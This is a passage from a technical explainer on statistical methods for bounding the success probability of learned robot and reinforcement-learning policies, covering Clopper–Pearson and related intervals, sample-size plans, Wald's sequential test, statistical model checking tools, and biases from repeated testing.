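where z is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. If every rollout succeeds, 1 − p̂ is zero, the margin disappears and the bound is 1. This happens after 100 successes in 100, and also after one success in one. A chain of subtasks that each succeeded once would appear certain to work.

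The problem grows as policies improve, because better policies get perfect scores more often. A policy with p = 0.99 succeeds in all of 100 rollouts about 37% of the time, and the Wald bound is then too high. At p = 0.999, this happens in 90% of tests. The bound can also be too high when some rollouts fail. A policy with p = 0.94 gets 97 or more successes in 14% of tests, and the Wald bound for 97 successes is 0.942, which is above the true p.

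Budde and colleagues calculated coverage for 50 runs at 90% confidence across the whole range of p. The Wald interval's coverage fell below 90% for many values of p, while that of the Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson intervals never did.

Wilson's interval also uses the normal distribution, but it calculates the standard deviation from each candidate value of p instead of from the observed success rate. The margin therefore doesn't disappear after a perfect score, and the lower bound becomes n/(n + z²), or 0.974 for 100 rollouts. Since this is above 0.970, it can't be valid for every p. A policy with p = 0.9735 gets a perfect score in 6.8% of tests, so the bound is too high more often than the allowed 5%.

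Some statisticians add a continuity correction, which widens Wilson's interval because counts are whole numbers. Meggendorfer and colleagues list the corrected interval as valid. In a later paper, Budde and colleagues, who include the same three people, report that its coverage is too low at high confidence levels when p is near 0 or 1. Since p is near 1 for subtasks, the later finding is reason enough to avoid the corrected interval here.

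With a uniform prior (every value of p equally plausible), the posterior distribution of p is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), and its 5% quantile serves as a lower bound. This equals the Clopper–Pearson lower bound for k + 1 successes in n + 1 rollouts, so using the uniform prior has the same effect as adding one unobserved success to the data.

After 100 successes in 100 rollouts, the extra success counted by the Bayesian method raises the lower bound only slightly, from the Clopper–Pearson value of 0.9705 to 0.9708. For a policy with p just below 0.9708, the Bayesian bound exceeds p in 5.15% of tests. The difference is larger after five successes in five rollouts, when the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.549 and the Bayesian bound is 0.607. A policy with p just below 0.607 would get a perfect score, and therefore a Bayesian bound above p, in 8.2% of tests.

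The uniform-prior method guarantees coverage only on average. If p were drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the bound would be correct in 95% of tests. Meggendorfer and colleagues explain that Wilson's interval and several others offer at best this kind of guarantee, in which high coverage at some values of p makes up for low coverage at others. An average over the whole range means little for a trained subtask, because values above 0.95 make up only a twentieth of that range.

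These intervals can still be a good way to describe results. Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least the stated coverage for every p, but for most p its coverage is higher than stated. With 100 rollouts, for example, the 95% lower bound never exceeds 0.970, so it is always correct for a policy with a higher p. A reader who wants a realistic estimate of the uncertainty may prefer Wilson's interval, whose error rate is sometimes 4% and sometimes 7%, to one that systematically overstates the uncertainty. A Bayesian interval is the right choice if the tester has real prior knowledge, such as the results of many similar policies.

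*Memory Without Curation*, for example, compares robot policies with and without memory, using 100 simulated trials per task on one benchmark and 50 on another. It plots a smoothed distribution of each success rate with a line at the mean. On the first benchmark, it reports that memory raised average success over nine tasks from 25.4% to 72.8%. If we pool the 900 trials behind the higher figure, the Wald and Clopper–Pearson lower bounds differ by only about 0.1 percentage points, so the choice between them doesn't affect any conclusion about a gap of 47 percentage points.

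Such an interval causes problems when someone uses its lower end as a guaranteed p_c in a high-level model. Authors can prevent this by naming the method and publishing the counts, so that anyone can compute a valid bound.

### Randomised bounds and shorter intervals

The Clopper–Pearson bound is overly conservative because success counts are whole numbers. With 100 rollouts, only 101 counts are possible, so for most values of p no cutoff gives an error rate of exactly 5%. Vincent and colleagues avoid this by adding a random number to the count.

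They draw U uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute the bound from K + U. The lower bound is the value of p that solves

Pr(K > k) + (1 − U) · Pr(K = k) = α

If U is 0, this is the Clopper–Pearson equation. As U approaches 1, the solution approaches the Clopper–Pearson bound for k + 1 successes. The randomised bound therefore lies between the Clopper–Pearson bounds for k and k + 1 successes. Its error rate is exactly α for every p strictly between 0 and 1, and it has the smallest expected shortage (the average amount by which a bound falls below p) of all valid lower bounds.

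After a perfect score, the equation becomes (1 − U) · pⁿ = α. For 100 rollouts, the lower bound is 0.970 when U = 0, 0.977 when U = 0.5 and 0.993 when U = 0.9. If U is above 0.95, the equation has no solution and the bound is 1, the same absurd answer that the Wald interval gives. This happens for 5% of perfect scores.

The guarantee still holds because high bounds are rare enough. At p = 0.99, a policy gets a perfect score in 36.6% of tests. The bound then exceeds 0.99 only if U is above about 0.863, which has a probability of 13.7%. The bound is therefore too high in about 5% of tests (0.366 × 0.137 ≈ 0.05).

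In a hardware test, a robot poured ice from a red cup into a sink in surroundings that differed from those in its training. With no other red object in view, it succeeded in 38 of 50 rollouts, and Vincent and colleagues report a 95% lower bound of 0.641. The Clopper–Pearson bound for this result is about 0.64, and a different draw of U could have produced a bound as high as about 0.66. With another red object on the table, the robot succeeded in only 4 of 50 rollouts, for a bound of 0.035.

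They also checked the coverage in simulation. For each of five tasks, they computed 100 bounds from 40 rollouts each and compared them with a success rate measured in 1,000 other rollouts. The bounds were correct 90% to 97% of the time, depending on the task. If the true coverage is 95%, the chance of a result of 90% or lower on a given task is about 3%, so one such result among five tasks is not alarming.

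Randomizing makes the bound tighter, but two people with the same data can then get different bounds. Someone could also keep drawing U until the bound is high enough, which would invalidate the guarantee. A tester can prevent this by committing to a public source of randomness in advance, but would still have to explain to a customer why the certified bound depends partly on a random draw. The improvement over Clopper–Pearson is noticeable mainly with few rollouts, which are too few to give the high bounds that subtasks need. The ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound is therefore the better choice for a chain of subtasks.

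The methods of Blyth, Still and Casella and of Wang produce shorter valid two-sided intervals than Clopper–Pearson, without randomness. A two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval reserves half the error allowance for each end, even when one end uses less than its half. These methods choose the intervals for all possible counts together, so they can use more of the allowance. Budde and colleagues describe them as intricate to program and very slow to compute, and Meggendorfer and colleagues conclude that the Blyth–Still–Casella interval and its relatives usually give results similar to Clopper–Pearson. They don't help with the composition theorem, because it uses a one-sided bound, which has only one end and for which Clopper–Pearson is already the best non-random choice.

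### A policy rejected with failures below the limit

*CORE-RL* (October 2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson method to policies from outside vendors, which the buyer can run but not inspect. The tester runs 10,000 simulated episodes for each policy and noise level. An episode fails if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget. The buyer accepts a failure probability of at most 5% and asks for 90% confidence.

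Without noise, one policy driving a simulated car missed the goal in 1.64% of episodes and exceeded the safety budget in 3.00%, and 4.60% of episodes had at least one of these failures. The upper bound on its failure probability was 5.10%, which is equivalent to a lower bound of 0.949 on its success probability. *CORE-RL* rejected the policy because the requirement was 0.95.

The rejection means only that 10,000 episodes were not enough to rule out a failure rate above 5% at the required confidence. The best estimate of the failure rate is still 4.60%.

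The 90% confidence applies to all nine noise settings at once, so each setting requires about 98.9%, under a correction explained in a later section. If the buyer had tested only the noise-free setting at 90% confidence, the bound would have been about 4.88% and the policy would have passed.

Results this close to a limit also depend on chance. The same policy passed when random noise disturbed its actions, with observed failure rates of 4.44% and 4.35% at the two noise levels and bounds of 4.93% and 4.84%. The noise probably didn't improve its driving. The difference between two such rates has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so chance easily explains the lower failure rates. When its sensor readings were noisy, with or without noise in its actions, the policy failed in at least 74% of episodes, and the choice of method made no difference.

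Hoeffding's inequality would have added 1.5 percentage points to each of these failure rates. The noise-free bound would have been 6.1% instead of 5.10%, and the two settings that passed would have failed. The bound for a simulated four-legged robot's policy, which failed in 0.81% of episodes, would have been 2.3% instead of 1.04%.

### Scores that are not pass or fail

Some tests produce a score, such as the total reward in an episode or the share of a table that a robot has wiped clean. The binomial distribution doesn't apply to these, but Hoeffding's inequality does, as long as every score must lie between known limits a and b. The margin then grows in proportion to the range:

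L = average score − (b − a) · √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

*CORE-RL* uses this formula for rewards, and its results show how much the bound depends on the limits. In one navigation task, a policy had an average reward of 26.45 over 10,000 episodes, but the lower bound on its expected reward was −273.54. The other policies with averages near 26 also had bounds near −273. These bounds are valid but almost uninformative, since a policy that earned no reward would also satisfy them.

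The margin is 300 points. At the confidence level used for each setting, the square root is 0.015, so this margin corresponds to an assumed reward range of about 20,000. If rewards in this task could vary by only 100 points, the margin would be 1.5 and the bound about 25. The four-legged robot had the same margin, but its average reward was 2,863, so its bound of 2,563 was informative. The limits on the reward have to come from the rules of the task, because the guarantee would not hold if the tester took them from the highest and lowest observed scores.

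A better bound uses the individual scores, not just their average. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the observed distribution of scores can differ from the true one. To get a lower bound on the mean, we replace the scores of the highest-scoring fraction ε = √(ln(1/α) / 2n) of the rollouts with the lowest possible score, a, and average again.

Suppose 100 rollouts all score 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 95% confidence, ε is 0.122, so Hoeffding's lower bound is 0.5 − 0.122 = 0.378. Replacing 12.2% of the scores with 0 gives a lower bound of 0.439, which halves the margin below the mean. Budde and colleagues prove that the two-sided version of this second method is never wider than Hoeffding's interval and at best half as wide. For pass-or-fail results, the two methods give the same lower bound because replacing successes with failures subtracts ε from the success rate.

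This lower bound also doesn't need an upper limit on the score. In the navigation task, where ε is 0.015, a lowest possible reward of −100 would reduce the average by only about 2 points, however high the rewards could go, and one of −10,000 would reduce it by about 150. Replacing the inequality with an exact calculation, as Vincent and colleagues do, can make ε somewhat smaller when there are few rollouts.

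Without any limits on the scores, no method can guarantee its coverage, because a very rare score can dominate the mean. Budde and colleagues illustrate this problem with a model in which a large reward has a very low probability. They computed 95% normal-approximation intervals from 500 runs each, and only about 39% of the intervals contained the true mean. Most samples had probably missed the large reward, so their data gave no sign that it existed.

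If a score has no natural limits, the tester can impose them by clipping, which means counting every score below a as a and every score above b as b. The simulation paper by Vincent and colleagues suggests this for trajectory costs. The bound then applies to the mean of the clipped score. Clipping high scores can only lower that mean, so a lower bound on it also holds for the mean of the original score. Clipping low scores raises the mean, so the bound no longer fully accounts for runs that scored below a.

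## Planning the test with sample sizes, sequential tests and statistical model checking

To plan a test, the tester starts with the claim they want to make and works out how many rollouts it requires. That number depends mostly on the kind of claim. At 95% confidence, estimating p to within 0.01 can take 9,701 rollouts, while 59 can be enough to show that p is at least 0.95. The composition theorem requires only lower bounds, so a tester who already knows the threshold for each subtask rarely needs a precise estimate.

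### Estimating p to within a margin

To estimate p to within ε, the tester needs an interval no wider than 2ε. Okamoto's inequality gives the number of rollouts directly. Its two-sided margin is √(ln(2/α) / 2n), and setting this equal to ε gives

n = ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence and ε = 0.01, this is 18,445 rollouts, whatever the value of p. Budde and colleagues calculate that the Clopper–Pearson interval needs at most 9,701. The interval is widest at a success rate of 0.5, so planning for that rate gives enough rollouts for any other.

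Good policies need far fewer rollouts. For example, 495 successes in 500 rollouts give a 95% interval from 0.977 to 0.997, which is already narrow enough. But the tester doesn't know the success rate before the test, and stopping as soon as the interval looks narrow enough breaks the guarantee, as the next section explains. Budde and colleagues describe a safe alternative, which is to test in two steps. Suppose the tester allots an error allowance of 0.01 to 200 pilot rollouts, and 198 succeed. The resulting 99% interval puts p above 0.954. The tester can then plan the second step for success probabilities in that range only, where about 2,000 more rollouts are enough with the remaining allowance of 0.04.

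Under Okamoto's formula, narrowing the margin increases the number of rollouts much faster than raising the confidence level does. Halving ε quadruples the number of rollouts, while cutting α from 0.05 to one in ten billion multiplies it by only 6.4.

Precise estimates are useful when no threshold has been set yet, such as when an optimiser must choose between routes whose success probabilities differ by a percentage point or two.

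### Showing that p exceeds a threshold

To show that p is at least p₀, the tester fixes a number of rollouts n and a number of failures c in advance. The policy passes if it fails at most c times.

The simplest plan allows no failures. A policy passes it with probability pⁿ, so one with p below p₀ passes with probability less than p₀ⁿ. Setting p₀ⁿ equal to the error allowance α and taking logarithms gives

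n = ln α / ln p₀

For a threshold of 0.95 and 95% confidence, this is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, which rounds up to the 59 rollouts used earlier. When p₀ is close to 1, ln p₀ is close to −(1 − p₀), so n is roughly 3 / (1 − p₀) at 95% confidence. Halving the acceptable failure probability therefore doubles the number of rollouts. Raising the confidence to 99% adds fewer rollouts, increasing the number from 59 to 90.

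If the plan allows c failures, n is the smallest number of rollouts for which a policy with p = p₀ would have c or fewer failures with probability at most α. A policy then passes exactly when its Clopper–Pearson lower bound is at least p₀. The table gives the number of rollouts at 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | To show p ≥ 0.90 | To show p ≥ 0.95 | To show p ≥ 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
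| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 |

On a real robot that takes two minutes per rollout, including the reset, 299 rollouts take ten hours and 1,049 take 35 hours. The tester can stop as soon as the policy exceeds the allowed number of failures, because no later result can change the outcome. A later section covers thresholds above 0.999.

### The chance that a good policy passes

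The 59-run plan keeps out weak policies, but it also rejects many good ones. A policy with p = 0.99 is well above the threshold of 0.95, yet it gets through 59 rollouts without a failure only about 55% of the time (0.99⁵⁹). Allowing more failures, with more rollouts to match, improves its chances. These are the chances of passing each of the four plans for a threshold of 0.95:

| Plan | p = 0.97 | p = 0.98 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.995 |
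|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 rollouts, no failures | 17% | 30% | 55% | 74% |
| 93 rollouts, up to 1 | 23% | 44% | 76% | 92% |
| 124 rollouts, up to 2 | 28% | 55% | 87% | 98% |
| 208 rollouts, up to 5 | 41% | 76% | 98% | 99.9% |

The difference is larger in a chain, where every subtask has to pass. If five policies all have p = 0.99, the chance that all five pass is about 5% with the 59-run plan and 91% with the 208-run plan. Testing all five takes 1,040 rollouts with the 208-run plan, compared with at most 295 with the 59-run plan.

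A plan that allows no failures only makes sense for policies that are far better than the threshold. A policy needs a failure probability about 58 times smaller than the acceptable one to have a 95% chance of passing. If the plan allows five failures, the policy has the same chance with a quarter of the acceptable failure probability. The labyrinth's detour required a success probability of 0.99. For that threshold, the plan with no allowed failures takes 299 runs, and a policy with a success probability of 0.995 would pass it only 22% of the time, while one with 0.999 would pass 74% of the time.

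Manufacturers face the same trade-off when they inspect a delivery by testing a sample of it. They can't test every item if the test damages the product, as the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* points out. Statisticians call the chance of accepting a bad delivery the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. The operating characteristic curve, which plots the chance of passing against the true quality, shows both. *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, explains how to choose a plan by specifying two points on this curve and solving for n and c.

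For a subtask, the two points are the threshold p₀, where the chance of passing must be at most α, and a better success probability p₁, where the chance of failing the test must be at most β. Starting from c = 0 allowed failures, the tester looks up the number of rollouts n that the threshold requires, calculates the chance of passing at p₁, and increases c until that chance reaches 1 − β. For p₀ = 0.95, p₁ = 0.99 and α = β = 0.05, the chances of passing at p₁ for c = 0 to 4 are 55%, 76%, 87%, 93% and 96%, so the test uses 181 rollouts and allows up to four failures.

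The tester can guess p₁, for example from training runs. If the guess is too optimistic, the policy is more likely to fail the test than the tester planned, but a pass is just as valid.

The cost rises quickly as p₁ approaches p₀. With p₁ = 0.98 the plan needs almost 400 rollouts, and with p₁ = 0.97 about 1,000. A formula based on the normal distribution shows why:

n ≈ [ (z_α · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

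where z_α and z_β are the normal quantiles for the two risks, 1.645 for a risk of 5%. The number of rollouts grows with the inverse square of the gap between p₁ and p₀. The formula gives 170 in the example above, where the exact answer is 181, so it is good enough for a first budget.

It also explains why *CORE-RL* rejected a simulated car policy after 10,000 episodes, even though the policy's failure rate of 4.60% was below the 5% limit. If 4.60% was the true failure probability, the test would have needed about 37,000 episodes at each noise setting to give the policy a 90% chance of passing.

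### Robot studies with ten runs

Tests on real robots are usually much smaller than this. In *HAF-VLA*, Gu, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a new way of controlling humanoid robots on six tasks, such as loading a washing machine and moving a box between tables. They ran each of five methods ten times per task.

If all ten rollouts of a policy succeed, the 95% lower bound on its success probability p is 0.741, so ten rollouts are too few to show that a subtask succeeds even three quarters of the time. A policy with p = 0.9 gets a perfect score in 35% of such tests.

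Gu and colleagues report average scores with partial credit for reaching milestones, so Hoeffding's inequality is the appropriate bound. Its margin for ten rollouts is 0.387. Their method averaged 93.3% on the box-moving task, which gives a lower bound of about 55% on the expected score.

The study aimed to compare methods, and the pooled results are more informative for that purpose. Over 60 rollouts per method, the new method averaged 68.3% and the best of the others averaged 53.3%. If the rollouts were independent, this gap is at least 1.7 standard deviations, which is decent evidence of an improvement. Comparisons on a single task are much weaker evidence. In a seventh task, the full method scored 86.7% and a version with different training weights scored 76.7%, a gap equal to one complete rollout out of ten.

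### Statistical model checking

Computer scientists arrived at similar tests while trying to verify software and communication protocols. Model checking uses a formal model of a system to work out, from all the states the system can reach, whether it meets a requirement. If the system behaves randomly, the requirement can include a probability, such as delivering a message within ten seconds at least 99% of the time. But the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the system.

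Statistical model checking samples runs of a model and applies a statistical test to the results. *Statistical Model Checking*, a manual page for the PRISM model checker, recommends it for very large models where normal model checking is infeasible. A subtask fits this scheme exactly, since each rollout is one sampled run and the requirement to test is that the policy reaches an exit state within its time limit with probability at least p₀.

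Statistical model checking can either test a probability against a threshold or estimate it, matching the two goals above. Younes and Simmons (2002), in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, test whether the probability is above or below a threshold. Their procedure only needs a way to generate runs, and it continues until the evidence is strong enough, so the number of runs isn't known in advance. Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, estimate the probability from a number of runs fixed in advance, and they present this as an advantage over Younes and Simmons's method.

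Hérault and colleagues tested their method on the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which people around a table have to share forks. They checked the requirement that whenever someone is hungry, someone eventually eats. With three philosophers, PRISM's exhaustive method took 0.4 seconds and sampling took 35 seconds. With 25, the model had about 10²⁴ states, and PRISM took 41 minutes while sampling took nine minutes. With 30, PRISM ran out of memory. The sampling tool handled 100 philosophers in a little over two hours, because it stores only one run at a time and the number of runs doesn't depend on the number of states.

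Their formula for the number of runs is 4 ln(2/δ) / ε², where δ is the error allowance. They used ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, which requires about 949,000 runs. Okamoto's formula gives the same guarantee with an eighth as many.

Their rule for checking a threshold can pass a subtask that falls short of it. To verify that the probability p is at least b, they test whether the success rate exceeds b − ε. With b = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, a success rate just above 0.98 would pass, but it shows only that p is above 0.97. To support the requirement itself, the success rate would have to be at least b + ε, which here is 1, the highest possible rate. A tester with a requirement this high needs a smaller ε or, better, one of the threshold plans above.

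Younes and Simmons set limits on both kinds of error, but their paper states some of the guarantees as the probability that a hypothesis is true after the test has accepted it. A test of this kind can't provide that probability without a prior distribution. Younes correctly states in *Acceptance Sampling and its Use in Probabilistic Verification* that the limits apply to the probability of accepting one hypothesis when the other is true.

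The procedure can also handle mistakes in judging individual runs. Younes and Simmons needed this for requirements that contain other probabilistic requirements, but it works just as well for a robot test with an unreliable scorer. If the scorer counts a failure as a success with probability at most β′, the observed success probability is at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − β′). If the scorer misses up to 20% of failures, a policy with p = 0.95 could appear to have p = 0.96, so the tester has to show that the observed probability is above 0.96. This takes 74 rollouts without a recorded failure instead of 59.

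*Probabilistic Verification for "Black-Box" Systems* covers the case where the tester can't generate runs on demand. It recommends Younes and Simmons's method whenever simulation is possible, because that method gives full control over the probability of a wrong result. With only a log of 59 old rollouts, by contrast, a tester can limit the chance of passing a weak policy to 5%, but can't reduce the resulting 45% chance of failing a policy with p = 0.99.

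### Applying it to learned policies

A model of an environment has a single success probability only once there is a policy for choosing actions. In what Gros and colleagues call deep statistical model checking, that policy is the neural network under test. The network picks the action at each step, and the checker samples the random effects (*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, 2023). The checker treats the network as a black box, so its size and structure don't matter. Gros and colleagues tried this on a driving task, where the network must reach a goal in as few steps as possible without hitting a wall (*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, 2021).

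Their implementation requires a formal model of the environment in a language called JANI. An ordinary simulator or a real robot doesn't come with one, but the statistics require only independent runs with a clear result. The formal model adds a precise, shared definition of the environment and the requirement.

The alternative, comparing a network's choices with an expert's, can be very misleading. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives the example of Frozen Lake, a game where the player crosses ice with holes in it. A network that agrees with the expert in every state except one, where it steps into a hole, has almost perfect accuracy, but it will lose most games if most routes go through that state. The paper therefore recommends simulating complete games with both the network and the expert and comparing their average rewards.

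### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Younes and Simmons based their procedure on a test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. After every rollout, the tester compares how well two values of p explain the results so far, and stops when one is clearly better. The steps are:

1. Choose a success probability p_low that is too low to accept and a higher one, p_high, that is good enough. The range between them is the indifference region, where either decision is acceptable.
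2. Choose α, the acceptable chance of passing a policy with p at or below p_low, and β, the acceptable chance of failing one with p at or above p_high.
3. After each rollout, with s successes and f failures so far, calculate R = (p_high / p_low)^s · ((1 − p_high) / (1 − p_low))^f.
4. Pass the policy if R ≥ (1 − β) / α and fail it if R ≤ β / (1 − α). Otherwise, run another rollout.

(Younes and Simmons use α and β the other way round and the inverse of this ratio. Their paper also prints the two decisions next to the wrong limits, so a program that copied it would pass weak policies and fail good ones.)

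With p_low = 0.95, p_high = 0.99 and α = β = 0.05, the limits for R are 19 and 1/19. The logarithm of R is easier to work with and starts at zero. Each success adds ln(0.99/0.95) = 0.041 and each failure subtracts ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.609. The policy passes if the logarithm reaches +2.944 and fails if it reaches −2.944.

Suppose the first 30 rollouts succeed, which brings the score to 1.24. Rollout 31 then fails, and the score drops to −0.37. If the next 81 rollouts all succeed, the score reaches 2.97 at rollout 112 and the policy passes. If rollouts 36 and 41 also fail, the score falls to −3.26 at rollout 41 and the policy fails.

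One failure cancels out about 39 successes, so the tester can replace the arithmetic with a short table:

| Failures so far | Fail the policy if the latest failure came by rollout | Otherwise, pass it if there are no more failures by rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 72 |
| 1 | – | 112 |
| 2 | 8 | 152 |
| 3 | 48 | 192 |
| 4 | 88 | 232 |

Wald's limits are slightly approximate, but we can calculate the exact error rates for this example. A policy with p = 0.95 passes 4.99% of the time, and one with p = 0.99 fails 2.9% of the time.

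The fixed plan for the same two risks needs 181 rollouts. The sequential test takes 113 on average if p is 0.99, 79 if p is 0.95, and 158 if p is 0.975, the middle of the indifference region. For bad policies, it saves fewer rollouts than these figures suggest, because a tester using the fixed plan can also stop at the fifth failure, which takes just under 100 rollouts on average when p is 0.95. Very bad policies fail the sequential test sooner. The policy for the upper lava room, with an estimated success probability of 0.88, would have failed after about 23 rollouts on average, whereas the published procedure used 300 for every evaluation.

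The ISO standard on sequential sampling (ISO, 2006) states that sequential plans have the smallest average sample size of all plans with similar statistical properties. It recommends them for high-quality products, where ordinary plans need so many samples that users accept a higher risk of wrong decisions or give up sampling.

Some tests run much longer than average, particularly for policies inside the indifference region. If such long tests are impractical, the tester can set a maximum number of rollouts and fail any policy that reaches it. This lowers a good policy's chance of passing but can't raise a weak one's.

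For the composition theorem, the required probability for a subtask should be the lower end of the indifference region. Younes and Simmons centre the region on the required probability, which here would be 0.97. But the 5% limit on wrongly passing a policy applies only at 0.95 and below, and a policy with p = 0.965 would pass much more than 5% of the time. The test gives only a pass or fail decision, so the value to enter in the high-level model after a pass is 0.95, however few rollouts failed.

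Running several simulators at once introduces a bias. Timeouts take longer than most successes, so the first results to arrive are better than average, and a tester who updates the score as results come in may pass the policy too early. Counting rollouts in the order they started, and waiting for the slow ones, avoids this bias.

### Defaults in statistical model checkers

Ready-made tools save programming work, but their guarantees depend on the statistical method they use by default. In a survey current as of October 2024, Budde and colleagues examined the tools they knew of, using the tools' papers, documentation and, in some cases, current versions. They counted a method as sound only if someone had proved its coverage guarantee.

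Eight tools let the user fix the number of runs. Five of them had a sound default method for this setting, and three of those five used Okamoto's inequality. Ten tools let the user specify a margin, and the tool then determines how many runs it needs. Only two of these had a sound default, and both used Okamoto's inequality.

Most of the other tools keep sampling until a confidence interval is narrow enough. PRISM uses an interval based on Student's t-distribution, and UPPAAL SMC uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which loses its coverage guarantee when its width determines when sampling stops. Budde and colleagues calculated that UPPAAL SMC's method, with a margin of 0.05 at 90% confidence, has coverage below 90% for some values of p. Two tools used a method by Chen that reached the required coverage in every case Budde and colleagues checked, but nobody has proved that it always does.

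The survey covers only the tools' default settings for estimating a probability. Several of the tools offer better methods as options, and a user can always export the counts and calculate a Clopper–Pearson bound separately.

Budde and colleagues also prefer Clopper–Pearson when the user specifies a margin. They recommend that the tool either calculate the number of runs in advance from the worst case, as in the figure of 9,701, or use a two-step method. They recommend Wald's test for testing a single threshold, which is sound as long as the user accepts either answer inside the indifference region. They have changed their own tool, MODES, to calculate the number of runs in advance from the Clopper–Pearson interval, although a table in their paper instead lists a corrected Wilson interval for the new version. MODES also offers several unsound methods, but its default settings favour sound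 ones.

### How the length of a subtask affects the budget

The sample sizes above do not depend on the length of a rollout. Testing a subtask that takes 1,000 steps requires the same 59 rollouts as testing one that takes 10 steps, so the total number of steps is proportional to the length of the subtask.

A time limit caps that length. Without one, the tester would have to decide when to give up on a run. Hérault and colleagues call this the main problem of their method, because the necessary length can grow exponentially with the number of states, even for a simple goal. A lower bound on the probability of success within the time limit is also a lower bound on the probability without one, because any run that reaches the goal within the limit would also count as a success without it.

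Length matters much more if the tester learns a model of each step instead of counting completed rollouts. In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) take this approach to a problem much like the labyrinth. They divide a map into rooms, train policies to leave each room in a given direction, and use a planner to choose between them. For every policy they also learn a simplified model of the room, from which the planner gets its success probabilities.

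They measure success with a discount factor γ slightly below 1. Reaching the exit after i steps counts as γ^i, so slow successes count for less, and only about the first 1/(1 − γ) steps matter much. If the model's prediction of the next state has an average error of L per step, the predicted and actual values can differ by γL / (1 − γ) on average, because the errors build up over those steps. To keep the sampling error in the total below ε, the error in L has to be below ε(1 − γ). Putting this into Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of steps they need:

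T ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²)

where δ is again the error allowance. For δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, which corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps, this is 150 million steps. Estimating a success probability with the same one-sided margin takes 14,979 rollouts by Hoeffding's inequality, or 1.5 million steps if each has 100. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, the model-based count grows a hundredfold to 15 billion, and the rollout count grows tenfold to 15 million.

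The two numbers serve different purposes, because Delgrange and colleagues get a model that they can analyse and reuse in larger maps, and their bound concerns how closely that model matches the real room. This bound is averaged across the states that the policy visits over a long period. A bound for the states where a run begins is wider, by a factor that grows with the average length of a run. The formula treats the steps as independent samples, although consecutive steps of a single run usually aren't independent.

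More steps can't reduce L itself, and their estimate of L tends to be too high in a random environment. They calculate it as 1 minus the average probability that the model gave to the observed transitions. A perfect model of a fair coin would get an estimate of 0.5, although its true error is zero. In the labyrinth, where 10% of actions misfire, a perfect model would typically have an estimated error of at least 0.18. With γ = 0.99, this would make the bound on the difference between predicted and actual values about 18, which is meaningless for a quantity between 0 and 1. In their experiments, with an agent avoiding moving obstacles on a grid, the predicted values were close to the observed ones, but the evidence for this came from actual runs and not from the bound.

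## Testing again after more data or more training

The test plans in the previous section fix in advance when a test ends, but testers often extend a test after a policy fails it. Suppose a policy fails once in 59 rollouts and so misses the threshold of 0.95. The tester runs another 34, because one failure in 93 is few enough to pass. If there is a second failure, they continue to 124, and so on. Each plan on its own passes a policy with p = 0.95 at most 5% of the time, but a tester who tries one after another gives the policy several chances to pass.

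| Looks at the data | Rollouts by then | Failures allowed | Chance that a policy with p = 0.95 has passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 93 | 1 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 124 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 4 | 153 | 3 | 10.6% |
| 5 | 181 | 4 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 208 | 5 | 12.6% |

The chance of wrongly passing the policy grows by less than 5% per look because the looks share most of their data. But it keeps growing, and a tester who never stopped looking would be certain to pass the policy eventually. *AnyRank* (2026), a method for ranking robot policies, traces many common forms of p-hacking to this kind of stopping. Wald's sequential test avoids the problem because its limits account for a possible decision after every rollout.

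### A two-step task with a wrong answer every time

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-step task to show how badly repeatedly checking the data can go wrong. The first step succeeds with probability p and the second always succeeds, so the whole task succeeds with probability p. A program that doesn't know these probabilities estimates both from samples, multiplies the two confidence intervals, and stops once the resulting interval is narrower than some width ε.

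Suppose the program has barely sampled the second step, so its interval for that step still runs from 0 to 1. The interval for the task then runs from 0 to U, where U is the upper bound for the first step, so its width is U. If ε equals p, the program stops as soon as U falls below p. The interval then no longer contains the true value, so every answer the program gives is wrong.

The program is also certain to stop eventually. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the observed success rate keeps deviating from p by larger and larger multiples of 1/√n. The margin of an ordinary interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a deviation eventually exceeds it. Kueffner and colleagues prove a general version of this for intervals that contain the observed rate and shrink at the usual speed, including Hoeffding's and Clopper–Pearson. For some value of p and any small enough error allowance, such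 an interval is certain to exclude p at some point.

"Sooner or later" can mean after an astronomical number of samples, though. Hoeffding's inequality is so conservative that they could not find a case in which existing programs based on it reliably fail. The six looks in the table are a better guide to the error in a realistic test.

### How the training loop favours lucky estimates

The training loop of Neary and colleagues doesn't pool rollouts from different rounds, because each round of training produces a new policy. If a subtask's estimate is too low, the loop is likely to train the subtask again and replace the estimate. If the estimate is high enough, the loop keeps it and moves on to another subtask. This biases the estimates upward, because those that are high by chance are more likely to be kept than those that are low by chance. An estimate that is high by chance also lets the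 optimiser require less of the other subtasks, since the optimiser treats it as a level the policy has already reached.

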